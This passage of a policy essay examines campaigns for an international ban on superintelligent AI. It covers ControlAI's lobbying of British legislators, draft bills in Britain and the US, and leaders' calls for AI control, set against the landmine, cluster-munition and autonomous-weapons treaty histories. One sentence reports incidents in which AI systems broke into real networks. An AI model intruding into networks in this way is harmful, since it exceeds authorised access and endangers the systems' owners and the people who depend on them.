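Finnemore and Sikkink argued that it also matters which states support a norm. It needs some critical states, those without which it would fail in its purpose. For landmines, these were the countries that made or used them, including Britain and France, which had done both. In 2017, 122 states, nearly two-thirds of the UN's members, voted to adopt the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Campaigners on frontier AI could sign up a third of the UN's members, about 64 countries, without including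 any that trains the most capable models.

### ControlAI in the British Parliament

A campaign that ministers will not meet can start with ordinary legislators, although they cannot negotiate a treaty themselves. In Britain that power belongs to ministers, but other members of Parliament can question ministers in public, amend bills and hold inquiries, and some later become ministers.

ControlAI chose this route and has published unusually detailed figures on the results. Its founder, Miotti, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Andrea (2026), says the aim is a critical mass of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. These countries would ban superintelligence at home, negotiate an international agreement and, if necessary, enforce it with inspections and sanctions. ControlAI thinks none of this can happen while most politicians have never heard of the risk,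 so it set out to tell them in person.

The campaign group had no contacts in Parliament and approached members without introductions. When a member agreed to meet, usually two staff explained why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then asked the member to sign a statement. The next step was for signatories to speak publicly, and the last was for them to use parliamentary procedures such as questions, debates, amendments and bills.

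García Martínez, who gave the briefings for ControlAI, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first signatures were the hardest to get. MPs and aides who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign it because it contained the word "extinction". One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they were supposed to do about the problem, and García Martínez has since raised practical next steps earlier in briefings. After 40 or 50 people had signed, signatories began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. This resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but within a single parliament.

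ControlAI's signatures slowed to about five a month after December 2025, from seven or eight before, although García Martínez also wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster. ControlAI passed 100 signatures that December, a little over a year after it started, and reached 125 in early May 2026. Staff may have turned to debates and legislation by then.

### How fast was it?

The fullest assessment of these results is by lgonza and a co-author, who compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three of its 9 to 15 staff did the parliamentary work. They had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5 per cent of the politicians they briefed who did not already support the campaign then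 signed.

Even if each of those meetings had been with someone new, that rate would give only about 80 signatures, so a third or more of the signatories probably did not need a briefing. Some signed by email, for example, or before their meeting began. The evaluators attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to messages from the public.

Zero Hour and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask are particularly useful comparisons. Zero Hour, a small group that campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, also asks individual legislators to back a specific position. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, the first national law to set binding climate targets.

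| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Staff working on Parliament | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of four UK legislatures | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement on extinction risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5½ years | 1 to 2 | Backed a particular bill |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3½ years, from launch to law | 10 to 20 | Signed a parliamentary motion |

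ControlAI recruited about 94 people a year and Zero Hour about 45. The evaluators count from December 2024 for ControlAI, but García Martínez says the briefings began that September, which would lower its rate to 75. That would still be well above Zero Hour's rate, and ControlAI's subject was much less familiar. When Zero Hour launched in 2020, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency.

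The Big Ask won the law it campaigned for, which makes it the harder standard for ControlAI to meet. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. In response, 412 MPs (64 per cent of the Commons) signed an early day motion, which registers an opinion and commits an MP to very little. ControlAI asks more of MPs, but it had signed up only about 7 per cent of them.

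Friends of the Earth had also drafted a bill, which MPs from three parties introduced in 2005 without the government's support. Ministers announced their own version 18 months after the campaign began. By then the Conservative leader, David Cameron, was also calling for a bill, and Labour did not want to look less green than its rivals. Britain's main parties have not yet competed in this way over superintelligence.

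### What the signatures leave out

The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft of the assessment. The evaluators also chose the campaigns for comparison, and they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. The signatures are easy to check because ControlAI publishes the names, but the conversion rate and the number of meetings are its own figures.

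The 125 agreed to a statement warning that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to deliver the binding regulation of powerful AI that it had already promised, but mentions neither a ban nor a treaty. García Martínez says the discussions moved on to prohibition as members came to understand the subject, but a member's name on the list does not show that they support prohibition.

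Signatures also don't show influence over the people who make the decisions. In British ministers' published diaries from October 2024 to December 2025, the evaluators counted 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department accounted for 314 of the 530, roughly five a week. Its ministers met Google and its subsidiary DeepMind 37 times, and all non-industry groups combined 28 times.

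These figures are a minimum, because meetings with officials and advisers mostly go unrecorded. They also compare different activities, since ministers are supposed to meet companies and ControlAI was concentrating on Parliament. But ministers decide whether Britain proposes a treaty, and companies had far more opportunities to talk to them.

### From a signature to a bill

García Martínez reports that by December 2025 MPs were calling for a ban on superintelligence in debates and asking about extinction risk in committee meetings. On 8 January 2026, a peer asked in the Lords that Britain prevent superintelligence from being developed in the country and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its help.

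Several speakers in the second debate were unconvinced, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought a moratorium could not be enforced. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted one but saw no chance of it while Donald Trump was president. Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that a one-sided halt would leave AI development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, made no commitment. She said Britain meant to be a global leader in developing AI and that this would keep it safest.

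In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government has since rejected the idea, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports.

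Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI had written it with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The definition of superintelligence in the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human intelligence.

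The draft also restricts what it calls precursors, so it covers much more than systems that nobody has built yet. Companies that supply a lot of computing power would have to keep records of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people. Automated AI research would become a crime if the AI worked without human approval at each important stage. People who broke the main prohibitions could go to prison for life, and companies could face penalties of up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

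Most unusually, the draft would legally require a minister to seek a treaty establishing a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. The minister would also have to hold an international ministerial meeting at least twice a year and report annually to Parliament on progress. The law could not make other governments willing to cooperate, but it would stop a government from quietly dropping the subject.

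Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Bills introduced this way rarely pass, because the government controls most of the debating time. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* made the same point about this bill. Sobel can also press the case as chair of Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a broader AI law and a single regulator that same month, as LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports.

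On 11 September ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The letter is better evidence of support for a treaty than the 125 signatures, because its signatories asked for one.

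The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It is looking instead at narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). ControlAI had taken only about two years to get from its first cold approaches to a bill, but it had not changed the government's position on a ban.

### Canada and the United States

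ControlAI has used the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and ControlAI now counts more than 30 Canadian supporters. The work led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. The witnesses included Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and two people from ControlAI. Unlike a private briefing, a hearing puts arguments on the public record and obliges members of several parties to listen. But most of the witnesses Andrea names came from groups that already wanted strict limits, so we can't infer much from the list about how persuasive they were.

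In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices by May, with little more than one full-time employee. Out-Law reports that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. That does not show that it contributed to the American bill, which has many other supporters.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The worst violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill's endorsers included current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The bill would also direct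 American policy towards international agreements and export controls that stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

The American bill covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems able to destroy or disempower humanity, while the British draft bill covers only systems that could overcome the state's authorities. The American bill would ban a model that was better than people at nearly everything but posed no danger to the government, and the British one might allow it. Negotiators would have to settle this difference before writing a treaty.

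The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control Congress from January and that some Republicans may help them regulate AI. Even so, only the president can negotiate a treaty for the United States, and Trump opposes anything that might slow the industry. Two-thirds of the Senate must then approve any treaty he negotiates.

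### Is an AI core group forming?

The closest thing so far is a group of leaders that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, assembled in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026) listed 22 leaders when it launched on 21 September. Some reports mistakenly counted 22 countries, but the leaders represented 20, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. More leaders have signed since.

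The list includes some promising countries. Canada, Norway, Ireland and South Africa were all in the core group on landmines and know how to run this kind of negotiation. Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates extend it beyond Western countries. But Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch. Twenty countries are about a tenth of the UN's membership, well short of Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold.

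The Call is also a much weaker text than the declaration that governments endorsed in Ottawa in 1996. The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. It also says UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The leaders do not ask for any ban or promise to start negotiations.

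It is hard to show that campaigners influenced the Call, and the direct evidence points instead to companies, scientists and incidents. Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to worries expressed by people in AI companies, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text mentions warnings from leading scientists and executives, and recent cases in which AI systems broke into real networks. ControlAI had staff in only two of the 20 countries, Canada and Germany, and Britain, where it had worked longest, did not sign at the launch. Still, other groups may have lobbied the signatories, and campaigners had spent years making such a text thinkable.

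On 22 September Burnham told other governments that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. He said Britain would be an "honest broker", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice itself.

On 30 November Burnham named the plan the Manchester Compact and set four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and be kept from people who would misuse it. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to 10 Downing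 Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports.

Campaigners have a better claim to some influence here. By late July, Sobel had asked in PoliticsHome for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency. The letter from more than 70 parliamentarians repeated the request 11 days before Burnham announced that it would be. But others were also talking to Burnham. The September announcement cited a meeting on AI that King Charles had convened the week before. In November Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. Burnham had also just spoken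 to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham took over only in July.

If the letter had any effect, it was on the choice of forum. The letter sought a treaty banning superintelligence, but the four aims contain no ban, so a company could meet all of them and keep trying to build superintelligence.

| | Ottawa invitation, 1996 | Call for Control, 2026 | Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 |
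|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Canada, then a core group | Finland and Norway | Britain |
| Aim | A ban on anti-personnel mines | Testing, common standards and perhaps a new institution | Agreement on four aims |
| Legal form | Treaty | Statement by leaders | No treaty proposed |
| Deadline | December 1997 | None | November 2027 |
| Draft text | Austria's, within months | None for the institution | Technical standards due before the Miami meeting |

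Neither of the new efforts is a negotiating mandate. The Call has no text or date, and the Compact has a date but does not promise anything binding. They also have different leaders. France has produced a separate text, the Paris Declaration, and the groups behind the three efforts only partly overlap. Stubb joined the Paris meeting by video, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). By contrast, the governments that wanted a landmine ban in 1997 were all working on the same draft.

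Their interests are also less simple this time. Canada lost very little by giving up landmines, but several of the governments now calling for control of AI also want AI companies to invest in their countries. In the January debate, Baroness Lloyd promised both a safer technology and five new zones for data centres. Such a government may be glad to host a summit on safety standards but much less willing to lead a campaign for a ban.

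Still, Axworthy didn't need anyone's permission to issue his invitation, and any of the 20 countries could do the same for AI. The two states that matter most would probably not come. Britain has chosen to work through the G20, where both are already members, but the G20 operates by consensus, so either could keep the word "binding" out of the Compact.

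## Negotiating forums and the power to block

Many international bodies, such as the G20, decide by consensus, while others vote. The difference matters most to a campaign that has wide support and a few powerful opponents. Such a campaign can make no progress for years under a consensus rule, then move to a forum that allows voting and get a treaty in less than two years, as the campaign against cluster munitions did. But its opponents probably won't join that treaty.

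### Who can block in each forum

Governments usually take a new weapons problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first. Its 128 member states make decisions without voting. The chair asks whether anyone objects, and silence counts as agreement, so one government can block a decision without allies or a convincing reason. The same rule applies to procedure, which means one government can hold up a meeting before it discusses anything substantive. In November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted its observers, who include NGOs, and the members had to hold their whole annual meeting informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024).

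In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote, and none has a veto. Most resolutions need a simple majority, and important questions need two-thirds of those voting. A resolution does not create a treaty, but the Assembly can use a resolution to call a conference to negotiate one, as it did for the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons.

Willing states can also hold a conference of their own and adopt the text by vote, as the landmine talks allowed.

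The last possibility is a regional body. The Council of Europe's ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, so no single member could have blocked the AI convention. Yet the United States, only an observer there, got the flexible wording it wanted on private companies. A state without a veto can still have a lot of influence if the others badly want it to join.

Under a consensus rule, a proposal can easily fail in a large forum even when each member is unlikely to object. Suppose that each of the CCW's 128 members independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.99 to the power of 128, or about 28 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, at least 43 members would have to vote against the same proposal to defeat it. On average only one or two would, so it would almost always pass.

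States do not decide independently. Allies consult, and a small country that dislikes a proposal may stay quiet if it knows that Russia will object. When objections cluster like this, consensus is more likely than the calculation suggests. If the only possible objectors formed a single bloc with a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of consensus would be 99 per cent.

More importantly, some states are more likely to object than others, and those that have a weapon are the most likely to defend it. If one of them is certain to object and the other 127 states are certain to agree, the average chance that a state will object is below 1 per cent, but consensus is impossible. Recruiting another supporter then affects the outcome only if it embarrasses the objector or helps to prepare a move to another forum.

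### How the cluster munitions treaty left the CCW

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters dozens or hundreds of smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and stay dangerous for years, like landmines.

NGOs founded the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2003. That year CCW members agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons after a war, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. At the review conference of November 2006, a few months after Israel used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon, about 25 states called for a new agreement. The United States, Russia, China and Britain were among the states that rejected a mandate to negotiate one, and the conference agreed only to more discussion. On its last day Norway announced that it would hold talks outside the CCW.

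Forty-nine governments met in Oslo in February 2007, and 46 of them committed to finishing a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would prohibit cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states took part in the final negotiation in Dublin and adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. Ninety-four states signed it that December.

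Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher, explains in an article for Just Security (2023) why the Oslo Process worked when the CCW had not. Governments had to accept the aim before they could take part. They had an early deadline, they worked closely with NGOs and survivors, and their rules allowed voting, though they never held a vote. A government that might have used a veto in the CCW knew it would lose a vote in Dublin, so it had reason to bargain.

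The hardest bargaining was over what counted as a cluster munition. The phrase "unacceptable harm" had allowed governments to join the process without agreeing on a definition, and several hoped to keep their newer models. One idea was to exempt weapons with a low failure rate or a self-destruct mechanism. Campaigners wanted the definition to cover every cluster munition unless a government could show that a type was harmless.

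The Israeli-made M85 submunition became the test case for exemptions. It had a self-destruct mechanism, and its supporters cited failure rates of around 1 per cent. A 2007 study by Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and bombs, put the rate in Lebanon at about 10 per cent. After that, it was hard to trust any exemption based on firing-range tests.

The convention exempts a weapon only if it has fewer than ten submunitions and each of them:

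- weighs more than four kilograms
- can detect and attack a single target
- has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- has an electronic feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails

France and Germany could therefore keep artillery shells that release two sensor-guided submunitions against tanks. Inspectors can check these criteria by examining the weapon, but they could not check a promised failure rate that way.

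The other dispute concerned joint operations. America's allies feared that their soldiers could face prosecution for serving alongside American forces that used cluster munitions. The United States stayed away from Dublin but pressed its allies on this point. The final text lets members take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapons. Members must discourage their use, and may not ask for them to be used when the choice of weapon is theirs alone. Campaigners saw the permission for joint operations as a serious flaw, but without it several NATO countries would probably not have signed.

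Britain changed its position more than almost any other participant. The political scientist Margarita Petrova examines how in *Rhetorical Entrapment and Normative Enticement* (2016). In March 2007 Britain gave up the cluster munitions it regarded as "dumb" and kept the M85, which it defended as safer for civilians. That defence made harm to civilians the test, so the evidence from Lebanon undermined Britain's whole case. Petrova calls this rhetorical entrapment. Britain could also expect praise for leadership if it changed sides, and she calls the attraction of such approval normative enticement. Two days before the Dublin conference adopted the treaty, Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced that Britain would give up all its cluster munitions.

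The decision was also easier because retired British generals had called for a ban that month and the clause on joint operations protected Britain's cooperation with American forces. Entrapment depends on a government having claimed to share the campaign's concern, so it would not work on one that openly puts military advantage first.

The United States later tried to negotiate a weaker protocol in the CCW that would have banned mainly older cluster munitions. In November 2011 about 50 states refused to accept it because they thought it would legitimize weapons that the Oslo treaty had banned. The consensus rule, which had protected the major powers in 2006, now allowed these states to block a protocol that the major powers wanted.

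### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as the coalition was then called, launched in London in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. Within six months governments moved the subject to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because most preferred to treat it under the law of war. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

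The group could do only what its mandate allowed, so campaigners fought over the mandate's wording at each renewal. At the 2021 review conference Russia, the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

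The 2023 mandate at least gave diplomats a text to work on. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, updated a draft after each round of talks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes the main disputes.

States negotiating rules on autonomous weapons disagreed about whether to describe the weapons as "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word because it was in the negotiating group's title and mandate. Most other states feared that it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. States also disagreed about whether the rules should apply only to weapons that identify, select and attack a target. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to require all three, partly to exclude guided missiles.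 Most others thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that a separate requirement would make the rules too narrow.

States came closer to agreeing on "context-appropriate human control and judgment", the chair's compromise wording for the role people must play. Most endorsed the phrase but disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan thought the law of war already required such control, while the United States called it useful guidance on how to comply with that law.

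In September 2025 Brazil presented a statement from 42 CCW members who were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. France, Germany and 12 other NATO members joined the statement, but Britain did not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. A year later 76 states held that position, including 70 CCW members, more than half of the CCW's membership.

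The expert group finished its work on 5 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final text no longer refers to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, or to whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. It still describes the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law, and affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty and helped to found the campaign, still thought the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

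Supporters had meanwhile been winning votes at the UN General Assembly in New York. Its First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament matters, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. The United States voted for the Assembly's 2024 resolution and against the one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

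Far more states voted for the UN resolution than the roughly 100 that supported binding rules in Geneva a month later. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has fewer members than the UN, and a vote for a resolution commits a government to very little. The resolution also couldn't bind the CCW, whose members make their own decisions.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia objected to the rules of procedure, so the conference had to cancel some of its formal meetings.

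Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter article published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Other reports support its main point. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The wording changed as follows, by Løvold's account:

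| Time | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first on the presumption that it would be a protocol, and then without that presumption |
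| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Supporters of a treaty first gave up their demand for a binding instrument, hoping to keep a commitment to negotiate prohibitions. Russia then rejected the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Under a voting rule, other states could have gone ahead without Russia, but the consensus rule allowed Russia to block them.

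Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. Thöni thought the agreement showed that diplomacy could still get results in a divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The Red Cross told states to find a way to act on the call from the 163.

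Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states had put off the problem for two more years. According to the Los Angeles Times, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a fourteenth year.

The result was a clear defeat for the seven countries' proposal, but it goes further than the earlier mandates. The experts worked on possible measures after 2021 and on elements of an instrument after 2023, and they must now write the instrument itself. Any state can still block a binding text in 2028.

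### Whether to stay in the CCW

Governments that want a treaty could work within the new mandate until 2028. Another option is Article 8 of the CCW, under which any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must call a conference open to all states. That would take 65 members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention. They adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so an opponent would probably claim a veto when the protocol came up for adoption.

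The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when a few states have blocked consensus elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Five days later its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The big powers had helped to shape the treaty, and the United States voted in favour while Russia and China abstained. However, the United States and Russia are the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Assembly could still adopt one over their objections, but they would be unlikely to join.

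The Assembly would also allow a wider treaty. The CCW deals with the law of war, while many states at an Assembly meeting in May 2025 wanted to discuss police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. Some small countries also have diplomats in New York but none in Geneva. Yet Bruun and colleagues report that most states at that meeting preferred the CCW for now.

The case for staying is that the CCW includes states that build the weapons. After the 2021 conference, diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries joined but none of them had such weapons, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). Governments may also find it easier to follow rules they helped write. The September report gives some support to this view, since the United States and Russia accepted language on human control that they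 could have blocked. The CCW also produced the protocol on blinding lasers, although the big armies had little use for those weapons.

However, a state can take part in talks for years, weaken the text and then refuse to join. Consensus only ensures that it does not object to the wording. Delay also favours the states developing the weapons, because each year more armies come to depend on them. A weak agreement may be worse than none. Austria warned the expert group that adopting a poor definition for the sake of consensus could damage the discussion for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The American delegation thought the group could have both quality and consensus.

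In World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, Carpenter argues that this choice overlooks the CCW's value to campaigners, who go there mainly to meet sympathetic diplomats and build a group of governments that can later leave together. Even a public failure helps, in Carpenter's view, because it turns opinion against the states that used their veto, a step that Petrova considers important in building a norm. By that standard, the 2021 conference was useful to the campaign.

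Carpenter also predicted that governments would meet again about a treaty within five years, and somewhere other than Geneva. They kept meeting in Geneva, including for the 2026 review conference. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference, whereas this campaign has now been through three, partly because no government has led separate treaty talks for it, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officers want states to consider a process outside the CCW, but it names no country that has offered to lead one.

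### What this means for frontier AI

The CCW covers conventional weapons, so it could not regulate the training of a general-purpose model. The obvious UN forum for that is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

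The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The Assembly asked it to discuss cooperation and share good practice, but gave it no mandate to negotiate. The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary that commits no one to anything, so no one needs a veto over it. The United States nevertheless stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, arguing that global control of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

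The Dialogue is also limited to civilian AI, because the UN handles military AI separately. But a treaty that limited how developers train general-purpose models would affect both civilian and military uses, so its negotiators would need a mandate that covers military AI or at least does not exclude it.

The General Assembly could grant such a mandate by vote, even if the United States objected. The governments behind September's Call for Control could also hold their own conference and set their own rules. Either route would avoid the deadlock that has held back the talks on autonomous weapons, but neither would make the United States and China more willing to join. The Oslo Process could achieve a lot without them because many of the countries that did join had cluster munitions to destroy, whereas few countries have a frontier AI developer to restrict.

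Governments could combine consensus and voting, as they did by accident with the Arms Trade Treaty. They would agree beforehand to negotiate by consensus for a fixed period, with the United States and China taking part, and then put the text to a vote. Either country could still refuse to join the treaty, but neither could prolong the talks for 13 years by objecting to a few words. However, both might refuse to start negotiating on those terms.

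The conditions for a treaty's entry into force can also give states a veto after it has been adopted. In 1996 India blocked a ban on all nuclear tests when it was before a UN body that works by consensus, so supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States, China and India are among those that have not, and 30 years later it is still not in force. A similar condition in an AI treaty would reassure members that they would not be restricting themselves while the leading developers carried on, but it would also let either the United States or China prevent the treaty from taking effect.

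## Protest, petitions and public opinion

A president who does not want a treaty can refuse to negotiate one, whatever the forum or voting rule. Campaigners hope public pressure will overcome that refusal by changing what the president gains or loses in domestic politics.

In the United States, voters who want talks can make the president's party lose seats. Congress can withhold money for weapons until negotiations begin, and allied governments facing protests may ask Washington to compromise. If the talks produce a treaty, public support can help it win Senate approval.

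Public support for a treaty can easily fail to produce one. Many people support an idea when a pollster asks about it but vote on the economy. Leaders may change their speeches but not their policies. Rival governments must also agree, and their citizens may have no way to pressure them. The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the early 1980s ran into all of these problems, and historians still disagree about how much it achieved.

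### The Nuclear Freeze

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to a meeting of peace groups. Several of the groups were already asking the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg suggested that they ask both superpowers to stop together, because most Americans would support that. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union halt all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. In it she argued that the two sides were roughly equal, so neither would lose by stopping.

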